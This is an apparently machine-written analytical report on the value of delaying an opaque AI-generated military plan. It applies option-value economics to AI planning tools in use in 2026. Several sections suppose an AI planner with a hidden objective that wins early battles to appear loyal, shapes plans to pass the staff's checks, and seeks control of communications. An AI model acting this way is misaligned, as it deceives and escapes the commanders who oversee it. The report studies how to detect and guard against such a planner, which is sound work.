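# The value of delay before committing to an unexplained AI-generated military plan

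## The choice between executing, refusing and waiting

When an AI system proposes a promising military plan that no one on the staff can explain, the commander can execute it, refuse it, or wait while the staff look for more evidence. The value of delay is the amount, if any, by which waiting is better than the best of the other two choices. Waiting can be better because a commander who postpones an attack can usually still launch it later, perhaps with less surprise, but cannot undo an attack already launched. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the same asymmetry for wild land that could not be restored once built on. Part of their answer was quasi-option value, the value of what one expects to learn by postponing an irreversible step, given that one postpones it.

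The planner is the AI system that produced the plan. An opaque plan is one whose reasons human staff cannot understand or check well enough to judge it on its merits. A hidden objective is an aim of the planner that its users did not give it and that the plan may serve against their interests. A commitment is a step that can be reversed only at a loss, or not at all.

### AI planning systems in 2026

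Military staffs normally draft several courses of action (alternative ways to reach the commander's goal), play each one out against a simulated enemy, and compare the results. The US armed forces now use AI in all of this work, and in deciding which targets to strike first.

Thunderforge is the clearest example of AI drafting plans. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* described the contract, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave to Scale AI. The unit wanted software that would draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and set out the advantages and risks of each. Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters for US operations in those regions, were to receive it first. By May 2025, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), Indo-Pacific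 Command was about to try Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. It is less clear how much the software helps. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* is promotional material, so the figure in its title calls for the same caution as any vendor's claim.

The Air Force intends to use AI on both sides of its wargames. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, Losey (2026) quoted Eliahu Niewood, the head of the service's studies and analysis division, as saying that the tools for exploring friendly courses of action work equally well for the enemy's. But if similar software is used to write the plan and play the opponent, the wargame is a weaker test of the plan than it looks.

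Transportation Command, which moves US troops and cargo around the world, put engineers on its operations floor during Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. They built about 33 applications in the first two weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). One summarised the previous day's movements and delays in about 15 seconds, a job that had taken four or five people hours. The command also uses AI to generate transport options for Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Strategic Command's commander said that AI was speeding up its decisions too, but that a human would stay in the loop on nuclear matters (DefenseScoop, *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI*).

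The largest system in use is Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts intelligence and operational data on a single map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, image-recognition models mark possible targets, then a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike each one, and language models help analysts interpret the enemy's intent and develop courses of action. All US combatant commands use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). In Iran it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, by CSIS's count, and Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reported the Pentagon's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) describes a larger role for AI, saying that Anthropic's language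 model Claude, running inside Maven, generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets on that first day. These figures do not show how well anyone chose the targets, and Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites critics who blame overreliance on AI for errors and civilian deaths.

The best public evidence on plan quality comes from three US Air Force experiments in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force says that AI made planning about seven times faster in DASH-1 without adding mistakes. For DASH-2, software teams had two weeks to build tools that matched weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported Major General Robert Claude's account of the results. Human staff drafted three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools drafted ten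 in roughly eight seconds, 400 times the rate. But not all of the machine plans were viable, because the tools made subtle errors such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more favorable and put the software's accuracy on a par with people's. Henley also mentioned a case in which only 70 percent of recommendations were valid, though one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent.

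DASH-3 set broader problems, such as moving aircraft to new bases or protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift at sea. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI tools needed less than a minute and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans passed. The figures of 70 and 97 percent do not establish a trend, because the tasks differed and the higher figure belongs to the best tool in the trial. Breaking Defense (2026) wrote only that "at least one" of the algorithms made fewer errors than the humans.

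All of these percentages depend on an evaluator who can tell whether a plan would work. People can still do this with most AI output. Maven puts a box around a suspected target, analysts confirm or reject the labels, and users can compare strike options by time, distance and fuel. The U.S. Air Force promotes its wargaming tool WarMatrix as one that people can audit, with results they can trace back to the evidence. The fully opaque plan is therefore a case to prepare for, and no public record shows a commander facing one yet.

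Inspection is becoming less effective, though, because of the volume of AI output rather than the brilliance of its strategy. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. In DASH-2, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. A staff officer could follow any one of those without really understanding the whole set. Kane and Chaudhry add that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates encourage too much deference from the people who are supposed to check them.

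### Whether an original plan has to be opaque

Andrew Hill, who holds a chair at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair, an Army officer, argue in *Alien Oracles* (2025) that inspection will fail for the plans most worth having. They start from the premise that advanced AI will devise strategies beyond human ability in some domains, because it finds patterns in more data than people can absorb and can learn by playing against itself, free of human habits. They claim that the more creative and less obvious a strategy is, the less a commander will understand it at first, because training selects the AI's methods for performance rather than ease of explanation. Asking the system for its reasons does not solve this, because it may give a plausible account that bears little relation to the computation behind the plan, and in wartime nobody has time to check. The commander must then either act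 on advice that makes no sense to them or reject it and risk losing to an enemy who uses AI with fewer scruples.

Their historical comparison is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. Ulysses S. Grant proposed to leave his supply lines and march deep into enemy territory to take the city from behind. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan reckless but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell.

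Grant's plan was original but not opaque. In *The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant*, he states the rule he broke, an "axiom in war" that a large army must work from a base of supplies and keep that base guarded. He also explains why he thought the army had to go forward and win: the elections of 1862 had gone against the war, volunteers had nearly stopped coming forward, and a retreat would have made it impossible to enforce the draft. He had meant to join forces with General Banks first. When Banks wrote that he needed at least ten more days and would bring only 15,000 men, Grant judged the time to be worth more than the reinforcements and pushed inland. Sherman could follow every step of this reasoning and still disagree, which made it an ordinary dispute about risk between two people who understood the plan.

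Hill and Blair give a better example, Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be pivotal, which shows that a strong move can baffle experts when they first see it. Go has fixed rules, a board that both players can see in full, and a score at the end, so everyone learned the same day that the move was good. In war, it takes longer to find out whether a decision was good, and the answer is less clear.

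Originality probably does make some plans harder to understand. But a plan can be very hard to find and still easy to check. Software that searches ten thousand routes may find one that the enemy has left unguarded, and a scout can confirm it. Checking is harder when a plan's merit lies in hundreds of small advantages that work only in combination. For such plans, Hill and Blair's claim that comprehensibility falls as creativity rises is plausible, although they support it with striking cases rather than measurements. They write only of "immediate" comprehensibility, which allows for understanding that comes later. Waiting may therefore let the staff judge an initially opaque plan on its merits.

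The Vicksburg comparison has another gap, which is more serious here. Sherman doubted Grant's judgement but had no reason to doubt his loyalty, and Hill and Blair themselves note that he knew and trusted Grant. A commander in 2026 may know an AI planner far less well, because US policy, as Kane and Chaudhry describe it, calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of their release.

### Honest error and hidden objectives

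An opaque plan that looks promising may be sound, it may contain a mistake even though the planner pursued the goal its users gave it, or it may serve a hidden objective. Hill and Blair address the danger of error, and they propose comparing several independently built AIs to expose hidden errors and biases. They do not discuss a planner with aims of its own.

The overlooked sensor in DASH-2 is an honest error, and bad inputs can cause others. According to Breaking Defense, a strike on the first day of the Iran campaign killed at least 175 people at a school next to a Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. More data, a rehearsal or a second opinion has a fair chance of exposing an honest error, because nothing in the plan is designed to conceal it. A planner with a hidden objective, however, has a reason to make the plan look good under whatever checks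 it expects the staff to run.

An error is harder to distinguish from a hidden objective when the planner has misread its instructions. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* calls the clear communication of intent to machines a major scientific hurdle, and a planner that misunderstands the intent is, in a sense, pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. In practice, the important difference is how the planner responds to correction. If the staff restate the goal and the planner changes the plan to fit, the fault was an error. A planner with a hidden objective would probably produce a revised plan that still served that objective in a different way.

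A commander who starts the operation and judges the planner by the first battles can learn something about honest error, because mistaken plans tend to fail, but very little about hidden objectives. A planner that needs human forces to carry out its plan needs them to keep going, so the plan should win its early battles whether the planner is loyal or not. The commander would see a difference only at the step that serves the hidden objective, when it may be too late to reverse course.

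Suppose, using invented numbers, that a commander thinks the plan is 80 percent likely to be sound, 15 percent likely to be an honest mistake and 5 percent likely to serve a hidden objective. The first battle has a 90 percent chance of going well if the plan is sound or serves a hidden objective, but only a 30 percent chance if it is a mistake. The overall chance of a good first battle is then 0.72 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.81. After a victory, the probability of an honest mistake falls from 15 percent to 0.045 / 0.81, or about 5.6 percent. The probability of a hidden objective rises from 5 percent to the same 5.6 percent, because the victory makes a mistake less likely but is just as likely under a hidden objective as under a sound plan. If serving a second aim makes the plan less effective in battle, early victories become slightly better evidence of loyalty, but a capable planner could keep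 that loss small.

### The three choices and what decides between them

A hypothetical plan from an AI planner calls for a joint force to shift its reserves, strike the enemy's supply hubs, and let the planner's own software route supplies and communications during the operation. The plan wins by a wide margin in the staff's simulations, but nobody can explain why the margin is so wide or why the plan requires the software to control the routing.

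Executing the plan is worth +100 in arbitrary units if the planner is loyal and −900 if the plan serves a hidden objective. The +100 is an average that allows for honest mistakes. Refusing is worth 0, which represents the result of the staff's next-best plan, so the +100 would be higher if that plan were worse. Waiting means holding the plan for three days while the staff test the planner, and then executing or refusing.

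Commanders may end up waiting without choosing to. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis in which leaders hesitated over AI recommendations and questioned the system's logic. Such hesitation uses up time whether or not it produces evidence, so a staff does better to decide in advance what it is waiting to find out.

Four quantities settle which choice is best:

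- **Credence (h)** is the probability the commander gives to the planner having a hidden objective that this plan serves. In the example it is 5 percent. Near zero, there is little reason to hold back, and when it is very high the commander should refuse outright, so waiting has most to offer somewhere in between.
- **Stakes** are the gain from a loyal plan and the loss from a disloyal one. Here the loss is nine times the gain, which is why a credence as low as 5 percent deserves attention at all.
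- **What a wait reveals** depends on two properties of the tests. The detection rate (s) is the probability that a test raises an alarm when the planner does have a hidden objective, and the false-alarm rate (f) is the probability that it raises one when the planner has none. If the commander would do the same thing whatever the tests showed, they are worth nothing, however much they cost to run.
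- **What a wait costs** is mostly lost opportunity. The surviving share (d) is the fraction of the plan's benefit still available afterwards, 90 percent in the example, so three days of waiting cut the gain from a loyal plan from 100 to 90. As d falls towards zero, waiting turns into refusal, except that the staff have spent the time as well.

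## Calculating what waiting is worth

The calculation is simplest if the tests are perfect, so that after three days the commander knows for certain whether the planner has a hidden objective. Real tests are less reliable, so the perfect case sets an upper limit on what testing the planner's loyalty can be worth. If certainty does not justify a three-day wait, neither does weaker evidence. The perfect case also requires only three quantities, which are the credence h, the stakes and the surviving share d.

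Economists worked out the method in two literatures, one on wild land and one on business investment. They define the option value of delay differently in each, and a staff that confuses the definitions can reach the wrong decision.

### Why a positive expected value is not enough

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and an article Claude Henry published the same year challenged the usual rule in cost-benefit analysis, which is to go ahead whenever the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. Applied to irreplaceable wild land, the rule leads to too much building too early, because owners who build this year cannot act on what they learn next year about the land's value. The expected gain from building now therefore has to exceed the expected gain from waiting, not just exceed zero.

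Even a risk-neutral commander, who cares only about the average outcome, should sometimes delay an irreversible step with a positive expected value, because waiting can have a higher one. Delaying for this reason is therefore not timid. Economists already used the term "option value" for a value that arose from risk aversion and could be positive or negative. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains that Arrow and Fisher called theirs "quasi-option value" to avoid confusion between the two.

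Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, use the example of a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use it to produce a cheaper crop, but only if its habitat survives. On their partly invented figures, the expected future benefit is $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it. But the plant might still prove more valuable than the development, and being able to find out before deciding is worth $0.328 billion. Development should begin immediately only if its benefits in the current period exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

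### The two-period model

Michael Hanemann brought the earlier work into one framework in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989). The model has two periods and one unknown fact, written θ (theta), which the decision-maker may learn between them. In the military case, the periods are the next three days and everything after them, and θ is whether the planner has a hidden objective. B1 is the benefit in the first period and B2 is the benefit afterwards. A 1 in the brackets means the plan is under way in that period, and a 0 means it is not. E[…] is an average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities.

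A commander who executes now can expect:

V(execute) = B1(1) + E[B2(1, θ)]

This formula contains no later choice, because the commander cannot recall the operation. A commander who waits, learns θ and then decides can expect:

V(wait and learn) = B1(0) + E[max{B2(0, θ), B2(1, θ)}]

The "max" picks the larger of the two amounts, so the commander takes the better action for each possible truth. If the three days bring no news, the commander has to choose on the averages:

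V(wait, learn nothing) = B1(0) + max{E[B2(0, θ)], E[B2(1, θ)]}

The two formulas for waiting have the same ingredients and differ only in the order of "E" and "max". With learning, the commander chooses separately for a loyal and a disloyal planner. Without it, one choice has to serve for both. Choosing separately can never do worse, since the commander could always make the same choice twice. (Mathematicians know the general result as Jensen's inequality.) The quasi-option value is the difference:

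Quasi-option value = V(wait and learn) − V(wait, learn nothing)

It is never negative. Fisher and Hanemann call it a conditional value of information, because it takes the wait for granted. It says nothing yet about whether waiting is a good idea, which also depends on what delay costs. If nothing is learned, the gain or loss from delay is the pure postponement value:

Pure postponement value = V(wait, learn nothing) − V(execute)

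Adding the two gives V(wait and learn) − V(execute), the full advantage of waiting over executing now.

The derivation assumes that evidence arrives at the same rate whether or not the project has begun. Fisher and Hanemann stress the importance of this assumption and think it reasonable for wild land, because people learn about a plant's medicinal value by studying it rather than by clearing its habitat. A military staff should notice the assumption because it would fail if an operation revealed the planner's motives as it went along.

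The other assumption is that the choice is all or nothing. *Information and the concept of option value* notes that some of its conclusions need changing when a landowner can develop any fraction of the land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning favours holding back in more cases than economists had recognised, though this result can still fail when a decision-maker is very unwilling to accept less in one period in return for more in another. The simple model is enough for a plan that the commander must accept or reject as a whole.

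### The worked example with perfect information

Since refusing is worth 0, B1(0) and B2(0, θ) are both zero. The loss of 900 from a disloyal plan is the same whether the commander executes it now or in three days. With the example's other figures:

- Executing now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 95 − 45 = 50.
- Waiting, learning nothing and then executing is worth 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 900 = 85.5 − 45 = 40.5.
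- Waiting for perfect information is worth 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 0 = 85.5, because the commander executes a loyal plan and refuses a disloyal one.

The quasi-option value is 85.5 − 40.5 = 45, because perfect information removes a 5 percent chance of losing 900. The pure postponement value is 40.5 − 50 = −9.5, because delay brings a 95 percent chance of losing 10 units of benefit. The net gain from waiting is therefore 45 − 9.5 = 35.5. The commander should wait, even though the planner is probably loyal and executing at once has an expected value of 50.

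The same result in symbols, with G for the gain from a loyal plan and L for the loss from a disloyal one, is:

Advantage of waiting over executing = h × L − (1 − h) × (1 − d) × G

The term h × L is the expected loss that the commander avoids by waiting, and the other term is the expected benefit that the delay destroys. Waiting for perfect information is better than executing as long as h × L is larger. With the example's stakes and credence, waiting is worth 95 × d and executing is worth 50, so waiting is better as long as d is above 50/95, or about 53 percent, which means a loyal plan can lose nearly half its value to the delay.

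The value of waiting also depends on the credence. When it is above 10 percent, executing now has a negative expected value, so the alternative to waiting is to refuse the plan.

| Credence (h) | Execute now | Wait for perfect information | Better of executing and refusing now | Net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 89.1 | 90 (execute) | −0.9 |
| 5% | 50 | 85.5 | 50 (execute) | 35.5 |
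| 10% | 0 | 81 | 0 (either) | 81 |
| 20% | −100 | 72 | 0 (refuse) | 72 |
| 50% | −400 | 45 | 0 (refuse) | 45 |

The gain from waiting is largest at 10 percent, where the commander would otherwise be indifferent between executing and refusing, and the information decides the choice. Below about 1.1 percent, the commander should execute without waiting. At high credences, waiting always looks at least as good as refusing, but only because the example assumes the tests use no resources. If they tie up people or equipment needed elsewhere, every figure in the column for waiting is lower, and refusing becomes the best choice at a high enough credence.

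### The investment tradition

Economists who studied business investment started from the call option, a financial contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) argues that a firm with a chance to build a factory holds something very similar, because it can pay to build whenever it likes or let the chance go. Building uses up the option, so the firm should count the option's value as part of the cost of building.

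His example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now brings in expected sales worth $1,100 in today's money, for an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, the expected profit is $386 in today's money. The firm should wait, even though it gives up a year of sales and could expect a profit from building now.

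In a model from 1986 that Pindyck works through, Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel dropped the assumption that the uncertainty ends after one period. The value of the project drifts up and down at random and never settles, so the firm has to decide how high the value must climb before it invests. The answer is the building cost multiplied by β/(β − 1), where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²)

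In this formula, r is the interest rate, σ is the volatility of the project's value (how much it typically moves in a year), and δ is the rate at which the firm loses income by not owning the project. When r and δ are both 4 percent and σ is 20 percent, β is exactly 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Raising δ to 8 percent lowers the threshold to about 1.4 times the cost. As δ grows without limit, the threshold falls to the cost itself, the same threshold the firm would use if it had to invest now or never.

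"Twice the cost" is not a sound rule of thumb for military decisions. McDonald and Siegel's firm watches a value that keeps changing, whereas the planner either has a hidden objective or does not, and waiting only helps the commander find out which. The financial shortcut for pricing an option also requires a traded asset whose value moves with the project's, and no traded asset tracks a planner's loyalty. Pindyck shows that one can instead calculate the expected value of each strategy directly and choose the highest, as the two-period model does. δ does carry over, as the counterpart of 1 − d, the benefit lost during a wait. In both models, a large enough loss from delay removes the reason to wait.

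### Two option values that are easy to confuse

Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) made the investment approach widely known, and economists then asked whether its option value was the same as Arrow and Fisher's. Fisher offered a proof that it was. Mensink and Requate argued in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* that the proof was flawed. They split Dixit and Pindyck's value into the value of new information, which is Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value, and the value of postponement by itself.

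*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), an earlier version of *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014), gives the clearest definitions. Traeger compares a decision-maker who can wait and expects to learn, one who can wait but expects no news, and one who must act now or never. The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. Dixit and Pindyck's value, which this report calls the real option value, is the best result available to the decision-maker who can wait and learn, minus the best available to the one who must act now or never. Traeger adds a "simple option value", which is what the chance to act later is worth, compared with never acting, if no news comes.

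| Value | How to calculate it | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-option value | Waiting with learning, minus waiting without learning | 85.5 − 40.5 = 45 |
| Pure postponement value | Waiting without learning, minus executing now | 40.5 − 50 = −9.5 |
| Real option value | Better of executing now and waiting with learning, minus better of executing now and refusing | 85.5 − 50 = 35.5 |
| Simple option value | Waiting without learning, minus refusing | 40.5 − 0 = 40.5 |

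The same split applies to the widget factory. Dixit and Pindyck's book doubles the figures in the example, and *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) adds the missing case, in which the firm waits a year and learns nothing. Building now is worth 600, waiting without learning is worth 545, and waiting with learning is worth 773. Learning adds about 227 and the delay costs about 55, which leaves a real option value of 173.

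The difference can change the commander's decision. Executing the plan now is worth 50 and the quasi-option value is 45, so a staff officer who compared only those two numbers would wrongly recommend attacking at once. Traeger proves that acting now is right only if its value exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value, which is 85.5 in the example. Comparing 50 with 45 treats waiting as if it meant giving up the whole plan in exchange for the information, but most of the plan is still available on the third day.

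The opposite mistake is to wait because the quasi-option value is positive. Suppose the enemy is moving quickly and a three-day delay would halve the benefit. Waiting for perfect information is then worth 0.95 × 50 = 47.5, and waiting without learning is worth 47.5 − 45 = 2.5. The quasi-option value is still 45, but executing now is worth 50, which is more than waiting even for perfect information, so the commander should execute now. The real option value is zero. It cannot be negative, because the commander is free not to wait.

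For a commander who would otherwise refuse, the two option values can agree. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, point out that the dispute depends entirely on what the decision-maker would do if no information were coming. At a credence of 20 percent, a commander who expected no information would refuse the plan today and still refuse it in three days. Delay by itself is then no worse than refusing, and both option values are 72.

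The terminology can still mislead, because official guidance uses it differently. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines the term as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two immediate choices. By that definition, the quasi-option value in the worked example is 35.5, not 45. A staff paper that quotes either number should also show the subtraction that produced it.

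The economists disagree about which value is more useful. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* finds little practical use for the quasi-option value. Traeger considers the Dixit–Pindyck value the simpler decision rule but thinks the quasi-option value better shows what the decision-maker is trading off. A military staff probably needs the separate parts, because different people have to estimate them. Those who test the planner know most about what waiting could reveal, while those who follow the enemy know most about how much of the opportunity will be left. If the staff report only the 35.5, the commander cannot see which group's estimate the recommendation mostly depends on.

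### Why bad news gives waiting its value

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, derived a similar rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) while trying to explain why business investment rises and falls so sharply. He argued that firms put off irreversible projects when they expect to know more soon. A firm should invest only if the loss from delay is greater than the probability that the investment will turn out to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. For the military plan, the loss from delay is 9.5 and the expected loss from a mistake is 0.05 × 900 = 45, so the commander should wait.

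Under Bernanke's rule, only the possibility of bad news is a reason to wait, because a commander who is ready to execute now would also execute after good news. Suppose the three days would also show whether a loyal plan is worth 40 or 160, with equal probability. The average is still 100, and the commander would execute in either case, so waiting is worth 85.5, the same as before. But suppose a loyal plan might instead be worth 300 or −100, again with equal probability and an average of 100. The commander would now cancel the plan if it were worth −100, so waiting would be worth 0.95 × 0.5 × 270, or about 128.

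The +100 is an average that already accounts for honest mistakes. If the tests could expose a serious mistake as well as a hidden objective, waiting would be worth more than 85.5.

A bigger prize does not necessarily weaken the case for delay either. If a loyal plan were worth 200 and a disloyal one −2,000, the expected value of executing now would rise from 50 to 90. The advantage of waiting would also rise, from 35.5 to 100 − 19 = 81, because the possible loss has grown along with the prize. Bernanke makes the general point that a project's expected value is an unreliable guide to whether to commit to it now. A project with a small expected profit can be worth starting at once, while one with a huge expected profit can be worth postponing.

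The reasoning so far applies to a commander who would otherwise execute the plan. For a commander who would otherwise refuse, waiting has value because the tests may clear the plan, while bad results would only confirm the refusal. At a credence of 20 percent, waiting gives an 80 percent chance of recovering a plan worth 90, which produces the 72 in the table. The staff should therefore know whether the commander is inclined to execute or refuse before they decide what evidence to look for.

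### What removes the case for waiting

The case for waiting requires that the step is irreversible, that more evidence will arrive, that this evidence could change the decision, and that part of the opportunity will survive the delay. If any of these conditions fails, it can be right to act at once.

If the commander could call off the operation without loss, there would be no reason to wait. Suppose the staff would learn the truth after three days in any case, and the forces could then return to their starting positions without loss. Executing now would be worth 0.95 × 100 = 95, compared with 85.5 for waiting. Most operations are partly reversible, so some loss would remain after a recall. Executing now is then worth 95 minus 5 percent of that loss, and waiting is better only if the loss is more than 190. In the example it is 900, because the commander cannot recall the operation.

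Waiting helps only if evidence arrives during the delay. If none does, waiting is worth 40.5, compared with 50 for executing. The OECD chapter likewise says that delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the ignorance, and Bernanke adds that uncertainty does not affect the decision to invest unless it is likely to shrink soon. The fact that a plan is puzzling is therefore not enough reason to wait, though holding back is a common instinct. Deep uncertainty about the planner may justify refusing, if it raises the credence far enough, but it justifies waiting only if somebody is going to learn more.

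The evidence must also be able to change what the commander does. Suppose that a plan serving a hidden objective would still beat the staff's next-best plan, and that executing it is worth +20 instead of −900. The commander would then execute the plan whatever the test results. Executing now would be worth 96, while waiting would be worth at most 86.5, even though the tests are perfect and the planner may well be disloyal. Similarly, if a higher headquarters has already decided that the attack will start on the fourth day, the tests cannot prevent a loss. Real tests can also be too unreliable for an alarm to change the commander's decision.

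Finally, waiting is worthwhile only if enough of the opportunity survives the delay. Pindyck notes that a firm may be unable to wait because its patent is about to expire or because a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one. An enemy who acts first can also close an opportunity. Waiting can therefore have irreversible effects too, as the OECD chapter observes of climate policy, where putting off the cost of controls allows warming that nobody can undo. The two-period model accounts for this with d, the share of the opportunity that survives.

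## Sorting the plan's steps by what can be undone

The worked example has so far treated the plan as a single irreversible act, so the commander always loses 900 if the planner is disloyal. Real plans consist of many orders, some of which a commander can cancel, losing only the fuel used, while others become permanent as soon as someone obeys them. The case for waiting depends on which kind of orders the plan contains. The staff must therefore break the plan into steps and estimate what it would take to reverse each one if they later discovered that the planner had a hidden objective.

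### Four questions about each step

A step here is the smallest action that someone could order or cancel separately. "Shift the reserves" is too large, because it covers loading the trains, leaving the old positions and arriving at the new ones, and the move becomes harder to reverse at each stage. For each step, the staff ask whether they could restore the previous state, what they would lose by doing so, how long it would take, and who else would have to cooperate.

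Restoring the previous state takes more than stopping the action. A ceasefire order ends a bombardment but does not rebuild the town. An assessment of what it takes to undo a step should therefore include both the effort of reversing it and any damage that remains afterward. The time a reversal takes also matters because the enemy can use it. A brigade that needs two days to return cannot help against an attack tomorrow.

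When staffs judge whether a step can be undone, they probably most neglect the cooperation it would need from others, because their own troops obey a recall and they can easily assume everyone else will too. Allies may refuse to change course a second time, and a host country that opened its ports under protest may not open them again. If a reversal depends on the enemy's restraint, the staff should ask what the enemy would want to do at that point.

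The three parts of the example's plan differ greatly in how easily they can be undone. The reserves could return in a few days if the railways stayed open, but they would leave a gap while they moved. Nobody can undo the strikes on the supply hubs. The commander could issue a single order withdrawing the software's control of supplies and communications, but the order would have to travel over communications that the software controls.

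### Pricing the way back

The Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler treated irreversibility as a matter of degree. In the older models of wild land, an owner who has built on the land can never restore it. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, let the owner restore it for a fee, at a fixed price for each unit. Applied to a military step that the commander either takes or does not take, the same change turns the formula for executing now into:

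V(execute) = B1(1) + E[max{B2(1, θ), B2(0, θ) − c}]

Here c is the loss from reversing the step, including any damage that the reversal cannot repair. The new "max" represents the commander's choice after learning θ (whether the planner has a hidden objective). The commander either lets the operation run or accepts the loss c to return to the position of someone who never started. If c is zero, executing now gives up no later choice. If c is so large that nobody would ever accept it, the formula reduces to the one for an irreversible act.

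In the example, the commander would reverse only on learning that the planner was disloyal, so the formula becomes:

V(execute) = (1 − h) × G − h × min(c, L)

G is the gain from a loyal plan and L the loss from a disloyal one. The formula uses "min" because a commander would let the plan run if reversing it did more harm than the loss itself. With h at 5 percent, executing now is worth 95 if reversal does no harm (c is 0), 90 if c is 100, 75 if c is 400, and 50 if c is 900 or more. Waiting is worth 85.5 whatever the value of c, so the two options are equal when c is 190, as before.

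These figures are based on the same assumption as before, that the staff learn the truth after three days in either case, and on a second, that the harm has not happened by then. If the step that serves the hidden objective comes on the second day, calling off the rest of the plan on the third prevents none of the harm, and c is 900 even if the troops could easily go home.

Staffs will often be unsure whether they can reverse a step. Suppose they estimate the loss at 100 if the reversal works and the full 900 if it fails, which happens with probability p. The expected loss from a disloyal planner is then (1 − p) × 100 + p × 900, which passes 190 when p is just over 11 percent. A reversal that works seven times in eight is therefore not quite good enough. Mäler finds a corresponding result for land: when nobody knows whether a change is reversible, the right amount of development lies between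 the amount for a change known to be reversible and the amount for one known to be permanent.

He also finds that partial reversibility weakens the general presumption for holding back. With a fixed price per unit restored, the prospect of better information can justify either a larger or a smaller first step, depending on the case. A staff therefore has to estimate c, because knowing that a step is "partly irreversible" is not enough to conclude that the commander should wait.

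### Six classes of commitment

Most steps in a military plan fall into one of six classes. The times in the table are rough, and a staff would replace them with estimates for its own operation.

| Class | What is lost | Time to reverse | Last moment to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal strikes | Lives, and usually the target | Never for lives; months or years for buildings | Weapon release, or shortly before impact if the weapon accepts new orders in flight |
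| Nuclear release and other launches beyond recall | Lives on a vast scale; the other side's nuclear restraint | Never | Launch for a ballistic missile; weapon release for a bomber |
| Escalation | The adversary's willingness to hold back | Unknown, because the adversary decides | Before the adversary commits itself to an answer |
| Force dispositions | Protection of the old positions; secrecy; order on roads and railways | Days to weeks | Before the gap opens or the enemy reacts to the move |
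| Cyber and intelligence operations | Secret access; the enemy's ignorance of a capability | Months or years to gain new access; never for the secret | Before the first use that the target might notice |
| Authority handed to automated systems | Skills, records and separate channels that people used before | Minutes on paper; weeks or months in practice | While people can still do the work without the software |

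One step can belong to several classes. A strike on a supply hub kills people, may provoke a response, and may reveal how the attacker found the hub. For such a step, the staff should use the last stopping point before any of these losses can occur.

### Lethal strikes and the school at Minab

A lethal strike cannot be undone. The enemy may rebuild a depot within weeks, but that only makes the strike less useful and does not help an attacker who regrets it. It is less certain how late the strike can be stopped. Aircraft can turn back, and some cruise missiles accept a new target in flight, so the technical limit can be very late. In practice, the last chance to stop is the last time somebody with the right information looks at the target, which may be much earlier.

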